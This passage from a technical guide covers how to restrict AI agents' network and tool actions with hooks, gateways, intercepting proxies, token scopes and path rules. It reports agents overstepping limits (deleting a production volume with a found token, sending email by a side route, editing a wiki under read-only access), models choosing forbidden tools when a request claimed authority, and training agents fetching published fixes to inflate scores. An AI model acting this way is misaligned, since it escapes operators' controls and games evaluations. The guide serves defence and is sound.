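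**Reads with side effects** are harder to spot because their names look harmless. Fetching a message may mark it as read, so that a colleague overlooks it, and a query to a cloud database may cost money for every gigabyte it scans. A SQL `SELECT` statement can call a function that changes data or reads files on the database server. Claw Patrol therefore extracts function names as well as the verb, and one of its sample rules blocks three PostgreSQL functions that can read files or stored objects. For an unfamiliar API, the defender can run each supposed read on a test account and compare the data, the audit log and the bill before and after.

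## Choosing where to check requests and making them readable

The inventory shows which part of a request names the operation. The defender must now choose where a checkpoint will read that part and, if necessary, refuse the request. There are four options. A hook is code that the agent program runs before each tool call and that can cancel the call. A tool gateway is a checkpoint for calls to declared tools, such as those offered over MCP. An egress proxy is a program outside the agent's control that all the agent's outbound traffic must pass through. The fourth option is the API provider, which can refuse a request based on the scope of the token sent with it.

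| Place | What it can read | What it misses | Who maintains it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | The tool, its arguments and often the user behind the task | Requests from programs that the agent starts | The team that runs the agent, or the agent's vendor | A separate integration for each agent program |
| Tool gateway | The tool, its arguments and the agent's identity | The agent's own shell and browser, and what a tool server does next | The company's platform team | Labelling every tool and keeping the labels current |
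| Egress proxy | Every HTTP request that passes through it, once decrypted | Actions inside a hosted service, and tool servers that connect by another route | The platform or security team | Decryption, which exposes all the traffic to the proxy |
| API provider | Every request that carries the token | The task behind the request | The provider | Little work, but only the limits that the provider offers |

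### Hooks and tool gateways

A hook runs before anything encrypts the request, so the defender needs no certificates to read the operation. It can also use information that never appears in the request. Waldrep, in *Webhook vs Egress*, gives the example of a policy service that refuses a powerful action because a user with few rights started it. A hook can also cover an agent that works entirely inside a hosted service. If an agent in Salesforce reads and changes Salesforce records, its requests never leave Salesforce, so the customer's proxy can't read them. Waldrep makes these points in favour of hooks despite developing an egress proxy, a rival design.

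The drawback is that the check runs only if the agent program calls the hook. A company may install hooks in its main agent platform but run another agent without them in a job on a build server. Even with a hook in place, the policy can cover only the command that starts a program, not the requests the program then sends. The policy service behind the hook can also fail. According to Waldrep, some platforms refuse the action after a timeout and others let it through. A defender can find out how a platform responds by switching off the policy service in a test environment and asking the agent to do something the policy forbids.

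A tool gateway sits between the agents and the tool servers, so one policy can serve many agents. However, it can't block an action that the agent can also take without a declared tool. In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, Greenberg retells the case of an agent that had no email tool but sent an email using an employee's own access. Greenberg recommends starting from the action, such as sending email, and listing every route to it: the declared tool, the shell, a browser that is already signed in, and any token in the agent's environment. For each route, the defender notes whose identity the mail service receives, because a call through the gateway may use an account with very few rights, while the shell and the browser have all the employee's rights.

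A tool server's own requests bypass the gateway too. If the server runs inside the company, the defender can route its traffic through the egress proxy. If another company hosts it, only its credential limits what the server can do.

### An experiment on written rules and filtered tools

Besides refusing calls, a gateway can leave forbidden tools out of the list the agent receives. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this with telling the model which tools it may use.

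Uppala collected 507 tools for services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and labelled each with a domain, such as payments or analytics. In each of 200 tasks, an agent from one domain received a request that called for a tool from another. In one task, an analytics agent received a message that said "I'm the CFO" and demanded an urgent refund of $5,000, which only a payments tool could make. Fifty requests named the forbidden action directly, 50 implied it, 50 claimed special authority and 50 put a harmless step before the forbidden action.

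Three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, they had between 71 and 182 tools from both domains and no guidance. In the second, they had the same tools and a system prompt that listed the permitted ones and forbade all others. In the third, the gateway returned only tools from the agent's own domain. The table shows the share of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool.

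| Model | No guidance | Written list | Filtered tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. The more informative result is that the written list worked unevenly. Claude Haiku 4.5 still chose a forbidden tool in 22% of the tasks that claimed special authority. Qwen did so in 58% of the tasks that implied the action, slightly more than its 52% with no guidance.

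These rates probably overstate the risk in normal use, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool every time. A further test let them decline and included 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the written list, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call on 99% of these, Qwen on 35% and Llama on 13%. Haiku's figure may reflect a general tendency to avoid tool calls more than compliance with the list, since it also completed fewer than a fifth of the harmless requests. All three models are small, and Uppala tried only one wording of the written list, so the percentages are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

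The difference between models matters more to a defender than any single rate. With the same instructions, Llama broke the rule in 8 of 200 tasks and Qwen in 74. A team that relied on instructions would have to measure the rate again whenever it changed the model or the prompt, whereas the filter works the same way with any model.

However, the filter sorted tools only by domain, so a payments agent would keep every payments tool, including refunds. Compared with the written list, the filtered one raised Llama's success on harmless requests from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, although the gateway refused no permitted calls. Uppala also checked each call when the agent made it, so the agent couldn't use a hidden tool by supplying its name.

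### How an egress proxy reads encrypted requests

An egress proxy can check the requests from an agent's shell that a tool gateway misses, but most of them use TLS. To read them, the proxy has to perform TLS interception. For the bug report to GitHub, this would work as follows:

1. The sandbox blocks every outbound connection except the one to the proxy.
2. The defender creates a certificate authority (CA), which is a key pair for signing certificates, and adds its certificate to those that the sandbox trusts. The private key stays with the proxy.
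3. The agent's program tries to connect to api.github.com. The proxy answers in GitHub's place with a certificate for that name, signed by the CA, and the program accepts it.
4. The proxy decrypts the request and reads its method, path, headers and body.
5. It compares them with the policy. If no rule permits the request, the agent gets an error and GitHub receives nothing.
6. If a rule permits the request, the proxy checks GitHub's real certificate, opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub and sends the request on. The response comes back by the same route.

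*WAREX* (2025), a framework for testing web agents, calls this "split TLS", because the proxy holds one encrypted connection to the client and another to the server. The proxy can alter traffic as well as read it, and WAREX uses this to insert faults into web pages and test how agents handle them.

Forcing an agent's traffic through a proxy requires network controls. Many programs look for a proxy's address in the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`, but a program can ignore them. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes how OpenShell enforces the routing. On Docker, it disables networking in the agent's container and leaves only a private socket that leads to the checkpoint. On Kubernetes, it uses a network policy. A design published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, uses firewall rules that drop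 all traffic except what goes through the proxy.

Installing the CA certificate can take some trial and error, because programs look for trusted certificates in different places. OpenShell sets six environment variables, including separate ones for Node.js, curl and Git. A program that uses none of these will reject the proxy's certificate, so its requests will fail. The failure is inconvenient but safe, unless someone fixes it by letting the program bypass the proxy.

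Some agents now come with interception built in. OpenAI added it to the proxy of its Codex command-line program on 20 May 2026, according to *Codex CLI MITM Hooks* (2026). Administrators can write rules for particular hosts that match the method, path and query parameters. Before that, teams had to add their own proxy or accept coarser rules.

### What happens without decryption

Many proxies can also run in pass-through mode, forwarding the encrypted traffic without decrypting it. The client opens such a connection with a CONNECT request, which asks the proxy for a tunnel to a given host and port. The proxy cannot read anything sent after that, so it can match only the host.

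A policy can therefore look much stricter than it is. *Workflows & Rules*, part of the manual for an egress proxy from the access-control company Permit.io, includes a policy for GitHub that amounts to this:

```
Domain *.github.com
  open_tunnel    all methods, no path
  read_repo      GET, HEAD
  push_commit    POST, PUT
```

The rule `open_tunnel` permits the connection, and no HTTPS request gets through without it. In pass-through mode, the default, it's the only rule that affects HTTPS, so a request to delete a repository would go through even though nothing in the policy seems to permit it. After the administrator switches the domain to intercept mode, the proxy checks each decrypted request against the other two rules. A GET request for a repository then succeeds, and a DELETE request for the same repository gets a 403 error without reaching GitHub.

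Decrypting traffic doesn't by itself restrict it. OpenShell decrypts TLS on every connection by default, but its proxy permits any method and path on a host if the administrator hasn't set the `protocol` field for that host. Even with that field and a set of rules, the proxy defaults to audit mode, which doesn't block any requests, so it's worth testing each host with a request that the rules forbid.

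### Connections that interception can't read

Some servers require a *client certificate*, which the client uses to prove its identity during the TLS handshake. A proxy that opens its own connection to the server can't do this unless it holds the client's private key. NVIDIA recommends OpenShell's `tls: skip` setting for such servers. OpenShell then passes the encrypted traffic through and can't apply request rules to it.

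Programs with *pinned certificates* accept only a certificate or key that their developers chose, so they reject the proxy's certificate even if the sandbox trusts the CA. If a program has no setting to turn pinning off, the defender can replace it with another client for the same API, such as curl.

SSH has its own encryption and doesn't use TLS. Git can use either SSH or HTTPS, but GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that personal access tokens work only over HTTPS. Switching an agent's repositories to HTTPS therefore lets the token's scope limit what Git can do. It also lets the proxy read the path, which shows whether Git is fetching or pushing code.

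Many database drivers use a protocol other than HTTP. OpenShell can permit their connections with `protocol: tcp`, but it then applies no request rules. To restrict which statements the agent can run, the defender needs either a gateway that can parse the database's protocol, such as Claw Patrol, or a database account with few permissions.

Only a host-level rule can limit a connection that the proxy can't read. OpenShell makes such exceptions harder to create by accident. If the proxy manages a host's credential, it rejects uninspected connections to that host until an operator sets `allow_uninspected_credentials` to true.

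### Privacy and delay

*Connection Escrow* (2026), which proposes an alternative to interception, describes how interception weakens privacy: the proxy "holds a key, sees all plaintext, and breaks the end-to-end property". For an agent, the plaintext may include source code, customer records, API tokens and everything the agent sends to its language model. Anyone who takes over the proxy can read all of this.

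The defender can reduce the exposure by decrypting only the hosts that fail the worst-operation test and leaving the others in pass-through mode. The proxy can also log the names of operations without storing whole request bodies. The CA needs limits too, because anyone with its private key can impersonate any website to every machine that trusts the CA. OpenShell creates a new CA for each sandbox and discards it afterwards, so a stolen key is of little use elsewhere. On a laptop, only the sandbox should trust the CA, because otherwise the proxy's key could also expose the owner's private browsing.

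*Connection Escrow* avoids the extra certificate by reading the text when a program hands it to its encryption library. The system holds back the encrypted data until a language model has checked the text. If the text doesn't arrive in time, for example because the program uses an unfamiliar library, the system blocks the connection. The data stays encrypted all the way to the server, but the system reads it before encryption, so the privacy gain is smaller than it may seem. The system is also slow because every write needs a call to the model.

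An ordinary proxy delays requests much less. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) applied the same policy in four places and measured how long each decision took, over five runs of 3,080 calls. The median was 39.5 milliseconds when the agent's code called the policy library directly, 43.9 for a hook, 54.7 for an egress proxy and 91.8 for an MCP gateway. All four figures include evaluating the policy and writing an audit record, so the proxy added about 15 milliseconds to the direct call's time and the gateway about 52.

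Other designs are faster. Uppala's gateway had a median of 1.5 milliseconds, but only for listing tools on a single machine with no network in between. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) tested a relay for calls to language models inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data secret from the machine's operator. The relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 outside the enclave, plus 12 milliseconds at the start of each session. The extra 2 milliseconds per request is a small delay to accept so that one fewer person can read the traffic.

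A single model call takes about a second, so none of these delays is a good reason to choose one checkpoint over another. The difference might matter for an agent that makes thousands of quick API calls from a script.

### Keeping the credentials at the proxy

A proxy that can change requests can also add the credential. This is called credential injection. The agent has only a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real token after the policy has permitted the request:

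```
Agent to proxy:    Authorization: Bearer <placeholder>
Proxy to GitHub:   Authorization: Bearer <real token>
```

NVIDIA's *Providers* describes how OpenShell injects keys into requests. When the sandbox starts, OpenShell puts placeholders into the environment variables where programs expect their keys, so the programs need no changes. The proxy can replace a placeholder in a header, a query parameter or the URL path, and newer settings also let it do so in text bodies. It refuses any request with a placeholder it can't resolve. Injection requires readable HTTP, so it doesn't work in pass-through mode.

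The main benefit is that a leaked placeholder is useless to anyone who can't send requests through the proxy. Using placeholders also reduces what an agent can find by searching its files, which is how PocketOS's agent got its token, but only if the defender has moved every real key out of the agent's reach. According to Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, the protection also fails if an attacker steals the CA's private key or redirects the agent's traffic to another proxy.

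Injecting a token hides it from the agent but doesn't restrict what the agent does with it. In an example from Cloudflare, the proxy adds a token to every request to a private code server's host name, so the agent can use all of the token's rights there. Permit.io's proxy lets an administrator attach the token to a single rule instead. In the policy for GitHub, the rule for POST and PUT adds a token and the rule for reading doesn't, so the agent reads public repositories without one.

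Sometimes the server repeats a secret in its response, which would reveal the secret to the agent. *HTTP Egress Proxy*, another page of Permit.io's manual, describes a filter that removes injected secrets from responses, though only on a best-effort basis.

Waldrep prefers the opposite arrangement, in which only the agent holds the keys and only the proxy has network access. An attacker who takes over the proxy then finds no stored credentials. This is a real advantage in pass-through mode but a much smaller one with interception, because the proxy can read the keys in the requests anyway. Injection therefore seems the better choice for hosts whose traffic the proxy decrypts, provided that the team protects the proxy as carefully as it would a password store.

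### What token scopes can limit

The provider's check needs no proxy or extra decryption, because the provider has to read the request anyway. How useful the check is depends on whether the available scopes limit the resources a token can reach, the actions it permits, or both.

| Token | Limit on resources | Limit on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Railway account token | None beyond the user's own access | None beyond the user's own rights |
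| Railway workspace token | One workspace | No choice of actions |
| Railway project token | One environment of one project | No choice of actions |
| Railway OAuth token | Workspaces or projects that the user selects | A role: viewer, member or, for workspaces only, admin |
| GitHub fine-grained token | One owner and, if desired, selected repositories | Read or write for each category |
| DigitalOcean custom token | One or more types of resource | For most types, read, create, update and delete separately |

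Railway's *Public API* recommends account tokens for personal scripts, workspace tokens for a team's shared automation and project tokens for deployments. None of the three lets the customer choose which mutations to allow. A project token for the staging environment would probably have saved PocketOS's production volume, but it would still have let the agent delete things in staging.

Of the four, only OAuth, in which a user logs in and grants an app limited access, offers a choice of which actions to allow. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists the choices as roles, so an app with the member role can do whatever a human member can. These roles are for apps that act on behalf of users, and someone who just wants a key for a script doesn't get the same choice. In August 2026, dimau asked on Railway's forum for a read-only token to protect a production environment (*Recommended way to work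 with Railway through AI Agents*), and the accepted answer was that Railway has none.

That answer suggested using Railway's MCP server and instructing the agent to ask before any destructive action. Uppala's results and the PocketOS deletion show that such instructions guarantee little. The MCP server is a better idea. Abdelwahab writes that its tokens are short-lived and that users choose which projects it can reach. Abdelwahab's further claim that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the tools limit only what the agent does through that server, and even there the defender has to check what each tool can do.

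**GitHub** offers many more permissions. A fine-grained token covers one user's or organization's resources, and its creator can restrict it to selected repositories. The creator sets a level for each category, such as Issues or Contents. The levels are read and write, and a few categories also have an admin level. Write includes read, and there is no separate level for deletion.

As a result, a single permission can cover very different actions. Write access to Contents lets an agent create, replace or delete a file. Administration is broader still. According to *Fine-grained repository permissions*, an independent guide, it covers a repository's settings, access, rules, visibility, transfer and deletion. On GitHub's feedback thread about *Fine-grained personal access tokens*, a user who wanted to automate creating repositories found that the necessary permission also allowed deleting them.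 The user decided not to use the API and asked GitHub to split the permission into creation, update and deletion.

According to GitHub, fine-grained tokens also can't access Packages or the Checks API, and outside collaborators can't use them to contribute to a repository. People who need to do these things may have to use the older "classic" tokens, which can reach every repository their owner can. In that case, it helps to give the agent a separate account with few rights, because a token can never do more than its owner.

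The cloud provider **DigitalOcean** shows that finer scopes are feasible. Until 2024, its tokens could have only read access or full access to all of a team's resources (DigitalOcean, 2024). It now has separate scopes for `database:update` and `database:delete`, and for viewing a database and viewing its login details. The token that PocketOS's agent found was meant for managing domains. On DigitalOcean, such a token could have `domain:create` and `domain:delete` without `block_storage:delete`, the permission to delete a storage volume.

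These scopes have the opposite weakness to GitHub's. They specify a type of resource but not an individual one, so `database:delete` doesn't distinguish the test database from the production database. DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens* also describes two broad scopes, `api:read` and `api:write`, that automatically expand to cover new API endpoints. An agent with one of these could gain access to new endpoints without anyone changing its token, so the narrower scopes are safer.

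### Waiting for providers to improve their scopes

There's a good argument that API providers should solve this problem. They already know what each of their operations does, while every customer with a proxy has to work it out from the documentation. One improvement at Railway would protect all of its customers, including those who don't know about TLS interception, even if someone stole a token. Greenberg also recommends making the decision at the service, because every route to an action ends there. Railway accepts at least part of the argument, since Abdelwahab writes that "Tokens should have scopes that match the task."

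But a company that runs an agent today can't wait for every provider to do this. The answer about read-only tokens came roughly four months after the PocketOS deletion, though Railway had changed its deletion process within days. An agent may also use five or ten services, and it could do the most damage through the one with the coarsest tokens. A proxy lets the company restrict access to all of them on its own schedule.

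Even with better scopes, the proxy would still have to check some requests, because a provider can't offer a permission for every customer's task. The issue-triage agent may add any of seven labels, and no provider is likely to offer a token with exactly that limit. It makes sense to start with the narrowest token available, since this usually takes a few minutes, and then compare its permissions with the inventory. For the triage agent, that token would cover one repository, with write access to Issues and read access to Contents. It would still let the agent close issues or change their titles, so the defender needs a proxy rule that refuses those requests.

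## Writing rules by HTTP method and path

Once a proxy can read requests, the simplest way to go beyond host rules is to match the method and path. In a REST API these usually identify the operation, so most lines of the inventory become one rule each. The usual mistakes are writing a path pattern that matches more or fewer paths than intended and assuming that a GET request never changes anything.

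### The parts of a rule

In OpenShell, the administrator writes rules under an endpoint, which is a host and a port. An allow rule specifies a method and a path pattern, and can also set conditions on the query parameters (the `name=value` pairs after the question mark in a URL). In a pattern, `*` matches exactly one segment (the text between two slashes) and `**` matches any number of segments. Each policy entry also lists the programs that may use the endpoint, so an entry can allow curl and block every other program in the sandbox.

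For an endpoint with `protocol: rest` and enforcement switched on, NVIDIA documents the following logic:

1. If no entry matches the host, port and calling program, the proxy refuses the connection.
2. If no allow rule matches the request, the proxy refuses it.
3. If a deny rule matches, the proxy refuses the request, whatever the allow rules permit.
4. Otherwise the proxy forwards it.

The order of the lines in the file makes no difference, because a deny rule always wins.

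A preset can replace the allow rules. The `read-only` preset permits GET, HEAD (which retrieves only a response's headers) and OPTIONS (which requests a list of what the server supports). `read-write` adds POST, PUT and PATCH, and `full` permits every method, including DELETE. The preset names describe the methods permitted rather than the effects of the requests. On GitHub, for example, `read-write` permits transferring a repository to another owner, which is a POST request, but blocks taking a label off an issue, which is a DELETE request.

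An endpoint can't have both a preset and its own allow rules, so a policy that allows broad reads and a few writes has to list the three read methods explicitly. If an endpoint has a protocol but neither a preset nor rules, OpenShell rejects the policy when loading it.

### A policy for two repositories

Suppose an agent maintains the documentation in acme/docs and reports faults in acme/website. It may read anything on GitHub that its token can see, write to the first repository and only open issues in the second. This policy adapts a sample from NVIDIA:

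```
network_policies:
  github:
    endpoints:
      - host: api.github.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: { method: "*",     path: "/repos/acme/docs/**" }
          - allow: { method: POST,    path: "/repos/acme/website/issues" }
          - allow: { method: GET,     path: "/**" }
          - allow: { method: OPTIONS, path: "/**" }
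          - allow: { method: HEAD,    path: "/**" }
    binaries:
      - { path: /usr/bin/curl }
```

| Request | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /repos/acme/website/issues` | List issues | Permitted |
| `POST /repos/acme/website/issues` | Open an issue | Permitted |
| `PATCH /repos/acme/website/issues/42` | Edit or close an issue | Refused |
| `POST /repos/acme/website/issues/42/comments` | Comment on an issue | Refused |
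| `PUT /repos/acme/docs/contents/index.md` | Create or replace a file | Permitted |
| `PUT /repos/acme/docs/collaborators/sam` | Give someone access | Permitted |
| `POST /graphql` | Depends on the body | Refused |

NVIDIA's version also permits PATCH on the second repository's issues. This lets an agent correct issues it has filed, but also close issues filed by other people. GraphQL requests to the same host stay blocked until someone writes separate rules for them.

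The collaborator request shows that the rule for acme/docs is too loose. The rule permits every method on every path below the repository, so an agent can add people, create webhooks and remove branch protection. It may also permit deleting the repository with a DELETE request to `/repos/acme/docs`, because NVIDIA describes `**` as matching any number of segments but doesn't specify whether that includes zero.

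It's safer to replace that rule with the writes the agent needs:

```
- allow: { method: POST, path: "/repos/acme/docs/git/refs" }
- allow: { method: PUT,  path: "/repos/acme/docs/contents/**" }
- allow: { method: POST, path: "/repos/acme/docs/pulls" }
```

With these three, the agent can create a branch, change files and open a pull request. The alternative is to keep the broad rule and add deny rules for the dangerous operations, but mistakes in deny rules are harder to notice.

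### A pattern that is one segment short

One sample in NVIDIA's manual, as of May 2026, gives an agent the `read-write` preset on api.github.com but denies three kinds of request. One of these is PUT on `/repos/*/branches/*/protection`, presumably to stop the agent from changing a branch's protection settings, such as the requirement that someone review a change before it is merged.

GitHub's path for those settings is `/repos/{owner}/{repo}/branches/{branch}/protection`. The pattern has five segments and the real path has six, because GitHub identifies a repository by an owner and a name:

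| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | `repos` | `*` | `branches` | `*` | `protection` | |
| Real path | `repos` | `acme` | `docs` | `branches` | `main` | `protection` |

The first asterisk matches `acme`, so the pattern requires `branches` where the path has `docs`, and the pattern as a whole fails to match. The preset permits PUT and no deny rule applies, so the proxy forwards the request. This follows from the documented meaning of the asterisk. One test request would show whether a particular release of OpenShell behaves this way.

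The other two deny patterns in the sample, `/repos/*/pulls/*/reviews` and `/repos/*/rulesets`, are also one segment short. The corrected pattern for branch protection is `/repos/*/*/branches/*/protection`. This covers only the main settings page. GitHub has addresses below it for individual settings, so a complete policy needs a second pattern ending in `/protection/**`. Branch names can contain slashes, as in `feature/login`. If the server accepts such a name unencoded, the path gains a segment, so `**` is safer than `*` for the branch.

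The same mistake in an allow rule blocks a call that the rule was meant to permit. An example command in NVIDIA's manual permits POST on `/repos/*/issues`, which has three segments, but GitHub's path for opening an issue has four. An agent that relied on this rule would get an error the first time it tried to report a bug, the denial would appear in the log, and someone would correct the pattern. A deny rule that matches nothing produces no error or log entry, so the mistake can last until the agent does what the rule was meant to prevent.

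For most agents, the `read-only` preset with listed writes is a better starting point than broad access with a few deny rules. It needs no rule for each read, and it refuses any write that nobody has considered. Deny rules can then block the few most damaging operations, in case someone later adds an allow rule that is too wide. Broad access does have advantages for an agent that does a developer's whole job, which may need dozens of operations and is interrupted whenever one is missing from the allow rules. It also lets the agent use harmless new operations as soon as the provider adds them, but it makes new administrative operations available too.

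Patterns in deny rules should generally be wider than those in allow rules. Blocking a harmless request costs some convenience, and it shows.

### The same policy in Coder's Agent Firewall

Coder makes software for running development environments, and its Agent Firewall filters what agents in them can reach. According to Coder's *Rules engine documentation*, a rule consists of up to three keys: `method`, `domain` and `path`. The firewall has only allow rules, and it refuses any request that none of them matches. The policy for the two repositories becomes:

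```
allowlist:
  - "method=GET,HEAD,OPTIONS domain=api.github.com"
  - "method=PUT domain=api.github.com path=/repos/acme/docs/contents/*"
  - "method=POST domain=api.github.com path=/repos/acme/docs/git/refs,/repos/acme/docs/pulls"
  - "method=POST domain=api.github.com path=/repos/acme/website/issues"
```

Without deny rules, there is no risk of one silently failing, but a broad rule can't have exceptions. The rules therefore have to list the writes to acme/docs one by one.

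A key that the author leaves out matches everything. A rule with only `path=/api/v1/*` therefore permits that path on every host on the internet, with every method. The wildcard also works differently from OpenShell's: in the middle of a path, Coder's `*` matches exactly one segment, but at the end it matches one or more. GitHub's firewall for its Copilot agent has a third convention, in which a URL on the allowlist permits that path and everything below it, as GitHub explains. A rule for the issues in acme/website would match these paths:

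| Path after `/repos/acme/website` | OpenShell: `/issues/*` | Coder: `/issues/*` | Copilot: URL ending in `/issues/` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/issues/42` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `/issues/42/comments` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `/issues/comments/99` | No | Yes | Yes |

In OpenShell, a PATCH rule on `/issues/*` therefore lets an agent edit issues, while in Coder it also lets the agent edit comments (the last path in the table).

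Coder's product overview, *Agent Firewall*, describes `domain=github.com` as covering all subdomains, but the rules engine documentation limits it to that exact host. A request to a subdomain will show which description is right for the installed version. The firewall's audit log helps with this test because it records the rule that allowed each permitted request. A reviewer can also search the log for a broad rule to see which requests it has allowed.

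### Query parameters, encoded slashes and capital letters

Sometimes the path isn't enough and the rule has to include a query parameter. Git over HTTPS is an example. To download code, Git first sends a GET request that ends in `/info/refs?service=git-upload-pack`, and then a POST request to `/git-upload-pack`. The names describe the server's side of the exchange, so "upload" here means that the server sends code to the client. To push code, Git uses `git-receive-pack` in both places. The following rules for github.com let an agent download any of acme's repositories that its token can read:

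```
rules:
  - allow:
      method: GET
      path: "/acme/*/info/refs"
      query: { service: "git-upload-pack" }
  - allow:
      method: POST
      path: "/acme/*/git-upload-pack"
```

A sample in NVIDIA's manual uses the looser condition `service: "git-*"`, which also matches the first step of a push. The push would still fail at its second step unless another rule permitted it, but the exact value makes the rule's purpose clearer.

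A URL can contain the same parameter twice, as in `tag=a&tag=b`. Some servers use the first value, some the last and some both. A proxy that checked only one value might approve a request because of a value that the server ignores. NVIDIA avoids this by requiring every value of a repeated parameter to match the rule. That is right for an allow rule, but it could make a deny rule too lenient, since one forbidden value among several might not trigger the refusal. NVIDIA doesn't describe a different behaviour for deny rules, so conditions on query parameters are safer in allow rules.

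Slashes cause a similar problem. A URL can represent a slash inside a name as `%2F`. If the proxy treats `a%2Fb` as one segment and the server treats it as two, they can resolve the request to different resources. OpenShell rejects such paths by default, but npm uses them for packages whose names include an organization, and GitHub requires them when a deployment environment's name contains a slash. The administrator can set `allow_encoded_slash` to true for an endpoint, and it's best to do so only for hosts where the agent's ordinary work fails without it. The agent in the example has no reason to manage deployment environments, so the setting can stay off for api.github.com.

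Capital letters matter too, because GitHub ignores case in owner and repository names. If the proxy's path patterns are case-sensitive, a deny rule for `/repos/acme/docs` won't match a request for `/repos/ACME/DOCS`. An allow rule for the same path won't match either, but then the proxy refuses the request, which is harmless. A deny rule that uses `*` for the owner and the repository matches however the request spells them.

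### Whether GET means read

All the policies above let the agent send GET requests freely. The justification comes from the IETF's HTTP standard, RFC 9110 (2022), which defines a method as *safe* if its meaning is "essentially read-only", so the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. The safe methods are GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE.

This definition covers what the client asks for, and the server may still do more. For example, the IETF notes that clicking on an advertisement sends a GET request and often charges the advertiser. The IETF also says that if a website puts the action in a query parameter, such as `page?do=delete`, its owner must disable that action for safe methods. It warns of "unfortunate side effects" if the owner doesn't, because search engines and other automated programs send GET requests to every link they find.

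A rule that permits only safe methods therefore relies on the owner of every permitted site to follow the standard. OpenAI has offered such a rule for Codex since 2025. According to OpenAI, users can limit the agent's requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, and choose which domains it may contact. When the feature came out, the preset list for software dependencies contained 71 domains. Willison, in *Codex agent internet access*, pointed out that any of them might offer a way to leak data, and called the advice to restrict methods wise. This limit removes the easiest way to send out a whole file, in the body of a POST request, but shorter pieces of data can still leave in the URL of a GET request.

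According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) and Business Today (2026), OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a public German wiki in 2026, although they reportedly had only read access to the internet. A read-only restriction therefore fails if any site the agent can reach accepts edits through requests that the restriction allows.

This is a strong argument against permitting GET on the whole internet, but a much weaker one against permitting it on api.github.com. GitHub documents what each of its GET operations does, and a defender can test the few that the agent uses, which nobody can do for millions of websites. If an agent needs to browse widely, the defender should assume that it can post on some of the sites it visits, and should not give it confidential data that would do harm if posted there. If a known host has one or two GET operations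 that change something, the defender can list the permitted GET paths instead of using `/**`.

### Searches that use POST

Blocking POST also stops some requests that only read data. Running `git fetch` on a GitHub repository over HTTPS uses POST, so an agent limited to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS can't do it. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) explains that many services also accept searches as POST requests, because a long query may not fit in a URL and because URLs are more likely than bodies to be logged. It gives the example of a POST request to `/feed` that contains search terms and a limit on the number of results. Someone who doesn't know the service can't tell from the method and path whether this request searches the feed or adds an item to it.

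The remedy is to allow POST on that exact path, once the documentation or a test has confirmed that the operation only reads. If the service uses the same path for searching and for adding items, a method-and-path rule can't separate them, and the checkpoint has to read the request body. Allowing POST on the whole host would also fix the search, but it would permit most of the host's write operations.

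Reschke and colleagues introduce a new method, QUERY, that would make such requests recognisable. A QUERY request carries a body, like POST, but is defined as safe, like GET. The IETF published the method as a proposed standard in June 2026, and InfoQ (2026) expects adoption to take years because clients, servers, proxies and caches must all support it. Presets that list only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS will refuse QUERY requests, so an agent may start to fail when one of its libraries switches to the new method. The defender can then add QUERY for the hosts that use it, after the same check as for GET, because a server may still change data when it handles a QUERY request.

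### Rules written for a task

In the training sandboxes of *Avalon-M1*, agents that had to repair open-source programs could often find the published fix. The researchers first removed it from the code's history in the sandbox, but in a later audit, agents had still downloaded the repository or the published fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others, so the training was rewarding agents for finding the answer instead of working it out.

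Cutting off the network wasn't always possible, because the setup had to copy repositories and install packages. The researchers therefore gave each sandbox its own policy, an ordered list of allow and deny rules on host, path and method. The proxy checks this list first, then presets for common package registries, and denies any request that matches neither. When it refuses a request, it returns a 403 error with the reason, so the agent's tools fail at once instead of waiting for a reply.

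The policy can also change during a session. Setup runs under one policy, and the environment switches to a stricter one before the agent's first command. Before the switch is complete, the proxy closes every connection opened under the old policy. Otherwise, a download that began during setup could continue even if the new policy forbids it.

Programs written in Go show why the rules have to fit the task. Go's public module proxy is a single host that serves packages from a vast number of repositories. An agent needs the proxy to install a program's dependencies, but the proxy also serves later versions of the program under repair, which include the fix. Copies of the repository under other owners' names can contain the same fix. Downloading a dependency and downloading the fix are both GET requests to the same host, so a rule can't separate them by host or method. The researchers put deny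 rules for the task's own repository and its copies ahead of the preset that permits Go packages. The denied paths differ from task to task because the program one agent has to repair may be a dependency another agent needs.

The order matters here, unlike in OpenShell, because the preset would otherwise permit the download before the proxy reached the deny rule. As with all deny rules, if the list omits one copy of the repository, the download succeeds without an error. Permitting only the packages that each program depends on would avoid this, but someone would have to list those packages for every task and update the list whenever a dependency changed.

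## Writing rules for operations named in the request body

Railway's whole public API is at one URL, so a method-and-path rule can't separate a harmless call from a deletion. Railway says the same API powers its dashboard, which means a POST request to that URL can do almost anything a customer can do there. Coder's rules can't match on anything beyond the path. For GraphQL APIs, agentsh's manual recommends falling back to a host allowlist, which is enough only if the host passes the worst-operation test. Otherwise the checkpoint has to read the request body to identify the operation.

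### How a checkpoint reads a GraphQL request

A GraphQL request usually has a JSON body, with the text of the operation in a field named `query`, even if the operation is a mutation. This one files a bug report on GitHub (the line breaks inside the operation are only for readability):

```
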